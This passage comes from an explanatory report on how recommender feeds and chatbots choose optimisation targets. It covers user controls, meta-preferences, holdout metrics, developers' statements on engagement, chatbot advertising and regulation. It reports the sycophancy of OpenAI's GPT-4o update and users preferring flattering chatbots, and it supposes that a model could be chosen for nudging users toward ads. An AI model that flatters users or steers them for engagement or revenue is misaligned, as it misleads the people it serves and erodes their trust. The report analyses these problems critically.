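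Like the earlier feed experiments, this one can't show how politicians and publishers would respond if a platform adopted one of these rankings. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow, because people who want an audience would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but some would probably learn to sound compassionate while making the same attacks. Members of the team are building GreenEarth, which will let users of the social network Bluesky choose feeds of this kind. It could provide some evidence.

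### Settings and plain-language instructions

Users could also tell a system what they want. Most can already mute a word, block an account or ask for less of something, but Cunningham and colleagues report that no more than a few per cent use these settings on most platforms. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting users and making the controls more visible.

Low use of an optional feature doesn't mean people are content without it. Internal Meta documents compared two ways of letting people hide like counts on posts. When people had to choose to hide them, 0.72% did. When the company hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. About a third of people seem to keep whichever setting they are given, so the company's choice of default strongly affects how many people hide like counts.

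When people do use controls, their choices are informative. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from rare negative feedback, such as a click on the cross in the corner of a post. Ranking with this model cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10% and led to a 3.3% rise in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time. But some people report or hide an opponent's posts to reduce their reach, so platforms limit how much such signals count.

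Users can't easily tell whether a control works. In their 2022 synthesis on human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues cite research in which fake controls made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects of real ones. A company should therefore check whether a control changes the feed as requested, as well as asking users whether they like having it. Even a working control can conflict with a person's welfare. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for more dieting videos, and it isn't obvious whether the system should show more of them.

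Specific, lasting requests are the easiest to follow. Pinterest users, for example, can specify a body type, hair pattern or skin tone, and Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* explains that the company can then prioritise matching content.

Users could ask for much more in plain language. A user might write "fewer arguments about the election, but keep the results", and a language model could turn that into changes to her ranking. The workshop's participants saw promise in this but were speculating. They also doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences, or that the system would have enough information about each post to carry out the requests.

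Assistants don't have the first problem, because their users already write in sentences. Someone can ask a chatbot to point out the flaws in her business plan before praising it. But instructions have less effect than post-training, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. She might also press thumbs-down when she gets the criticism she asked for, and if the company trains on that rating, the training will work against her instruction.

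### What people want to want

Settings and surveys record what a person wants now, but that may not tell us whether she would welcome a change in her tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that we can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing her meta-preferences, meaning what she wants to want.

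Suppose two people watch the same cookery videos and both come to like mushrooms. One had always wanted to like them, and the other is annoyed that she now craves them. Their clicks are identical, and the recommender played the same causal role in both cases. A penalty on preference shift, such as the one Carroll and colleagues tested, would therefore apply equally to both. The system could distinguish the two cases only if it had information about which tastes each person wanted to have.

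Ashton and Franklin distinguish guilty pleasures, which a person likes but wishes she didn't, from pleasures she is glad to have. They treat her wishes about her future tastes separately from both, because she may feel guilty about a soap opera without wanting to stop enjoying it.

They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as films carry ratings to warn viewers about their content. It could also show the user what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let the user say whether that description fits.

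The second suggestion is easier to carry out because it needs only the system's current estimate. Asking for consent requires a forecast of how a video will affect one person, and Carroll and colleagues' model made large errors even with simulated users. People would also tire of frequent requests and might agree without reading them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first learn to change the meta-preferences and then obtain consent that looks valid. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

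### Using feedback to find faults

A company can have people read users' complaints, work out what went wrong and write a test for it, instead of rewarding a model for each thumbs-up. LinkedIn uses user reports similarly, to decide which posts its human reviewers should look at first. Meta has surveyed users about whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation or other problems in the past week, which can reveal harassment that its classifiers miss.

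A mistaken complaint then takes a reviewer a few minutes and doesn't change the model. Praise for a harmful answer does no damage either. But skilled staff are expensive, can examine only a tiny fraction of the feedback, and may overlook a problem that affects few people. Complaints also can't reveal faults that users don't notice. And the method stops being purely diagnostic once developers penalise a fault in training, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in GPT-5.

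### Measures kept out of training

A company can reserve some measures for checking the system. Cunningham and colleagues describe four places where a metric can act as an objective: in the ranking formula, in launch tests, in comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who didn't get the new features, and in goals for the whole company. If the company leaves a survey out of the formula but uses it to pick the winner of every launch test, the survey is still a target.

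Suppose ten versions of a feed are equally good and their survey scores differ only by chance. If the company launches the version with the highest score, that score will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. If it uses the survey only to reject the lowest-scoring version and chooses among the rest on other grounds, the chosen version's score will be only about 0.17 standard errors too high on average. A measure therefore stays much more trustworthy when the company uses it only to reject a version than when it uses it to pick the winner.

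Such a measure must also be sensitive enough to detect harm. Changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes, such as well-being or polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability requires about 6,300 answers in each of two groups. If 2% of people respond, the company must ask around 630,000 people in total.

Facebook's change to meaningful social interactions shows how a broad measure can miss a problem. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between people with and without the new ranking, and in another test the number reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A veto based on either result would not have stopped the change. One platform at the workshop reported that narrow questions work better. It could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it very hard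 to improve general well-being.

#### Slower changes and vetoes without numbers

People take around three months to adjust to a change in ranking, according to industry experience cited in Stray and colleagues' report on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A company that changes its ranking formula every week will therefore judge each change before users have adjusted to it, and will struggle to tell which change caused a later problem. It could change the formula less often and still update its predictions about new posts every minute, which would keep most of the benefit that ByteDance found in fresh data. Slower changes would also delay improvements, so the company would need an exception for reversing a clearly harmful version. The case for slowing down rests mainly on theory and industry experience, not on experiments that compare fast and slow schedules.

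Some faults have no metric when they first appear. OpenAI has promised to let qualitative findings block a launch. Such a rule can catch these faults, but it can also give one tester's taste too much influence, or be ignored when a release is urgent. The rule would be stronger if the company recorded testers' concerns before anyone saw the A/B results, and required a written reason for overruling those concerns.

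### Why some proxies hold up better than others

Any new measure, including survey answers, becomes less reliable when the system optimises for it. At first, a survey answer records what a viewer thought of a video that the system chose for other reasons. Once the system chooses videos by predicted survey answers, it will also pick videos whose predictions are too high. Creators may also start asking viewers to press "satisfied", just as they now ask for likes.

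The Prosocial Ranking Challenge caught one such fault in time. The researchers had meant to promote posts that showed nuance, but removed their nuance classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments. They didn't systematically validate the language model that guessed what Republicans and Democrats would value, so Diverse Approval tested predicted approval from both sides, which may differ from their actual approval.

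Metrics labelled as satisfaction can also end up measuring engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting biased satisfaction labels and tests it on top of Kuaishou's survey-based system. The "user satisfaction metrics" in its seven-day live test were retention, time spent, videos viewed, likes, follows, forwards and comments. All of them improved, but none directly measures whether people were satisfied.

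Still, some proxies make it easier than others for something worthless to score well. A misleading title gets a click as easily as an honest one, but a viewer surveyed after watching knows whether the video matched its title. The survey removes that error, but not the errors she can't see.

Combining proxies helps if their errors are different. In the earlier model of value plus error, with equal variances, a post that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the score is instead the average of two measures with separate errors of that size, the expected value rises to 2, but it stays at 1.5 if both measures have the same error. A persuasive falsehood may improve a viewer's survey answer and also make her more likely to return, so combining those two measures would do little to correct the error. A rating from an evaluator who checked the facts would help more.

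## Who chooses the target, and what limits their choice?

The companies that run feeds and assistants choose their own targets, and outsiders normally cannot see which ones they use. Some developers of assistants publish what they are aiming for, which lets outsiders compare the product with its stated aims.

### What developers say about engagement

In August 2025, a few months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI can easily log a return visit, but it often can't tell whether someone did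 what they came for. Return visits are therefore more likely to decide a launch, and the New York Times reported that they influenced the decision in April 2025.

OpenAI also has a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a section called "No other objectives", in which OpenAI commits to optimising answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" means OpenAI may still try to increase the time on site that it considers good for people. The company says the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so a notification designed to bring people back might not fall under it.

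Anthropic uses a document called *Claude's Constitution* to train its chatbot, Claude. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and to avoid fostering excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which is very close to the earlier definition of endorsement. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support.

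These describe good behaviour, but a company still needs a number when it trains a model or chooses between two versions. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as described, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### Which claims can outsiders check?

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't flatter people or encourage dependence | Largely, with test conversations, though these say little about months of use by one person |
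| ChatGPT's ads are labelled, and some paid plans have none | Yes, by using the product |
| Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers | Partly, by comparing accounts with and without ads |
| OpenAI doesn't optimise answers for revenue | No, this needs the reward signals and launch records |
| OpenAI doesn't sell conversations to advertisers | No, this needs the company's records |

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tests whether models follow the specifications that their own developers have published. In the main analysis, a model from the same developer judges the answers, so the audit measures whether the developer is consistent. The judge could miss a fault that it shares with the model being tested. OpenAI has also released its own test scenarios for the Model Spec.

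Comparing accounts with and without ads would reveal whether an answer changes when an ad is about to appear. If both accounts use the same model, the comparison would not reveal whether OpenAI had chosen that model partly because it brought in more advertising revenue, since the answers would be identical.

In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the GPT-4o update, four former US government technologists asked for records showing who had approved the launch, which safety metrics OpenAI had used, and what score would have stopped it. They noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI has since published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, but outsiders can't tell from those scores how bad a result would have to be to block a release.

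### What each kind of income rewards

OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with its users', because people who get real help will keep paying. A simple calculation supports part of this. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the United States. Suppose that each message costs the company 1 cent to answer and earns it 2 cents where there are ads (both figures are invented).

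| How the user pays | Monthly margin at 20 messages | Monthly margin at 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| $8 subscription, no ads | $7.80 | $6.00 |
| Ads only | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| $8 subscription with ads, as in Go | $8.20 | $10.00 |

A company that charges only a subscription earns more from a customer who gets her answer quickly and leaves. If the company shows her ads, it earns more when she stays longer, even if she also pays for a subscription.

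Subscriptions remove a company's reason to prolong conversations, but the company still has a reason to bring people back, because they have to renew. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months, and if 5% cancel, it lasts twenty. Halving cancellations therefore doubles the average revenue from each new subscriber, whether people stay because the assistant is useful or because it flatters them.

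Companies also pursue growth for its own sake. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes a "flywheel" in which better products bring adoption, which brings revenue. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that ChatGPT should be the app that delivers the most value, explicitly not the one where people spend the most time. She also wants everyone to have a chat model "they love to talk to". Both aims are reasonable, but enjoyment is much easier to measure with a thumbs-up than value is.

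### Advertising in chatbots

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did. OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026 and began showing them in the United States the following month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then. Only the Free and Go plans have ads.

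In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers, that they are labelled and separate, and that advertisers don't see conversations. It says people can turn off personalisation and will always have a way to avoid ads. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and that it puts users' trust and experience before revenue. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

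ChatGPT's ads depend on behavioural data. In its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells advertisers that they can pay for views or clicks, or have the system optimise for conversions, such as purchases. The system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, some signals from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs the ad auction.

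OpenAI calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't give the formula on the help page, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.02, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.05. The products are 0.10 and 0.15, so the lower bid wins and pays 0.10/0.05, or $2 per click. The weighting protects users from irrelevant ads whose sponsors can outbid others. But if relevance means the predicted chance of a click, it is the same proxy that Google's advertising engineers use, with the same faults.

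OpenAI says it tries to keep ads away from sensitive conversations. Its *Ad policies* include a category for personal vulnerability, which covers grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. The rule matters because people may be easiest to influence in these conversations, but it works only when the system recognises such conversations. OpenAI also says in the policies that the permitted categories of advertising may expand.

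#### Pressure to grow

OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. That is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, although many of those users were in countries or on plans without ads. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* says OpenAI forecast $2.5 billion for 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI is on course to reach that amount. Digiday sees a dilemma, since the intimate data that make users' conversations valuable to advertisers are also the riskiest to exploit.

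*OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (Geo News, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began testing a new ad format, agents sponsored by businesses. A promise to keep ads separate from answers is easy to understand when the ad is a box below the text, but it will need restating if the user is talking to the advertiser's own agent.

Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Claude is a space to think* that there will be no ads, no sponsored links and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even ads kept separate from the model's answers would give a company a reason to increase how long people use its product and how often they return. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and it used the pledge in a Super Bowl advertising campaign, so the pledge is good marketing as well as a constraint. The company says it will explain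 its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision.

### Has revenue changed how chatbots behave?

The best evidence concerns growth, not advertising. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in late 2025 that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement and hurt OpenAI's business goals. It said the company then spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise engagement without making the model sycophantic again. If this is right, commercial goals affected what staff worked on, but the report doesn't link any particular change in the model's answers to revenue. It also shows that OpenAI accepted a commercial loss to make the model safer.

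Concerns about advertising rest mainly on argument. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI has promised not to train its models this way. Anthropic gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and surroundings, but one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Neither example measures the effect of advertising.

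Advertising could still affect answers without anyone instructing a model to sell. Suppose two versions of a model are equally helpful, but one tends to end answers about travel by asking for dates and a budget, which makes a hotel ad below the answer more relevant. If the people choosing between the versions look at advertising revenue, they will pick that one. Advertising would then have influenced all the answers, even though each was written independently of the ad beneath it. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise answers for revenue rules this out only if it covers decisions about which version to launch as well as training.

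Most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested would steer customers when told to, but this doesn't show whether anyone is using that ability in a chatbot with ads.

### What the law regulates

A legislator can regulate the target itself, the interface, what a company discloses, or the outcome. Few laws address the target directly.

| Measure | What it regulates | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
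| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Disclosure | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommenders |
| Same act, Article 38 | Interface and ranking data | Very large platforms offer a feed that isn't based on profiling |
| Same act, Articles 34 and 35 | Outcome | Very large platforms assess and reduce serious risks, including to mental well-being |
| European Commission guidelines on minors (2025) | Target | Recommenders give children's explicit feedback priority over their behaviour |
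| California's SB 976 (2024) | Ranking data and interface | No personalised "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Disclosure, interface and outcome | Companion chatbots remind minors to take breaks and follow a protocol for suicidal users |

The European guidelines come closest to specifying a target, but they are advice on how to comply with the act. Laws that restrict personal data don't limit the choice of target. For example, a feed that shows everyone the day's most-clicked posts still maximises clicks, even though it uses no reader profiles.

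The Commission has also used the act against particular designs. TikTok Lite, a version of the app, gave users points for watching videos. After the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's main app broke the act because of its endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested effective screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. If a final decision goes against a company, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

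#### American courts and states

American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over compulsive use have focused on how the platforms are designed. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In the same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about children's safety and what Meta had told the public. Verdicts like these make some harms more expensive for companies but don't determine what a company should optimise instead, and higher courts can overturn them.

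The First Amendment may limit how states can regulate feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's ranking as protected expression when it applies the platform's own content standards. The court expressly left open whether feeds that respond solely to how users behave are also protected. A company that defends its feed as a neutral reflection of clicks could therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that admits to making editorial choices. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's feed law, SB 976, stand while the case against it continued, but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

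Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. An early draft of California's SB 243 went further, requiring companies to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the law requires interruptions in long conversations but doesn't stop companies from training chatbots to prolong them.

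### Should anyone else have a say?

One argument for leaving the choice to companies and users is that people want different things. Anthropic worries about imposing its own idea of what is good for different individuals, and a government would have the same problem and more power to impose its idea. A target fixed by law would also be a proxy, and publishers would learn to game it while the law stayed the same for years. A government could also choose measures that favoured it politically.

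Competition lets companies make different choices. ChatGPT has ads on its cheaper plans and Claude has none, so somebody who dislikes ads can switch products or pay for a more expensive plan. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives software developers broad latitude for a similar reason, arguing that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Advertising also helps pay for free access, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription.

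Competition works best against faults that users notice, such as ads, because they can leave. Users can't see a reward signal, and many like its effects. More than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot. A developer that gives up flattery may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. A rule for all developers would remove that disadvantage. The case for such a rule is strongest for children, who are less able to judge the product and seldom choose its terms.

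Outside limits have their own weaknesses. Few people change a setting, so a right to an unprofiled feed may do little unless that feed is the default. Chronological feeds showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content, so requiring them could increase people's exposure to it. Detailed rules on ranking would need better evidence than anyone has about which rankings leave people better off.

An audit requires less agreement about what is good for people. OpenAI has already said it doesn't optimise answers for revenue, and an independent auditor with access to its reward signals, launch decisions and staff goals could check whether that is true.
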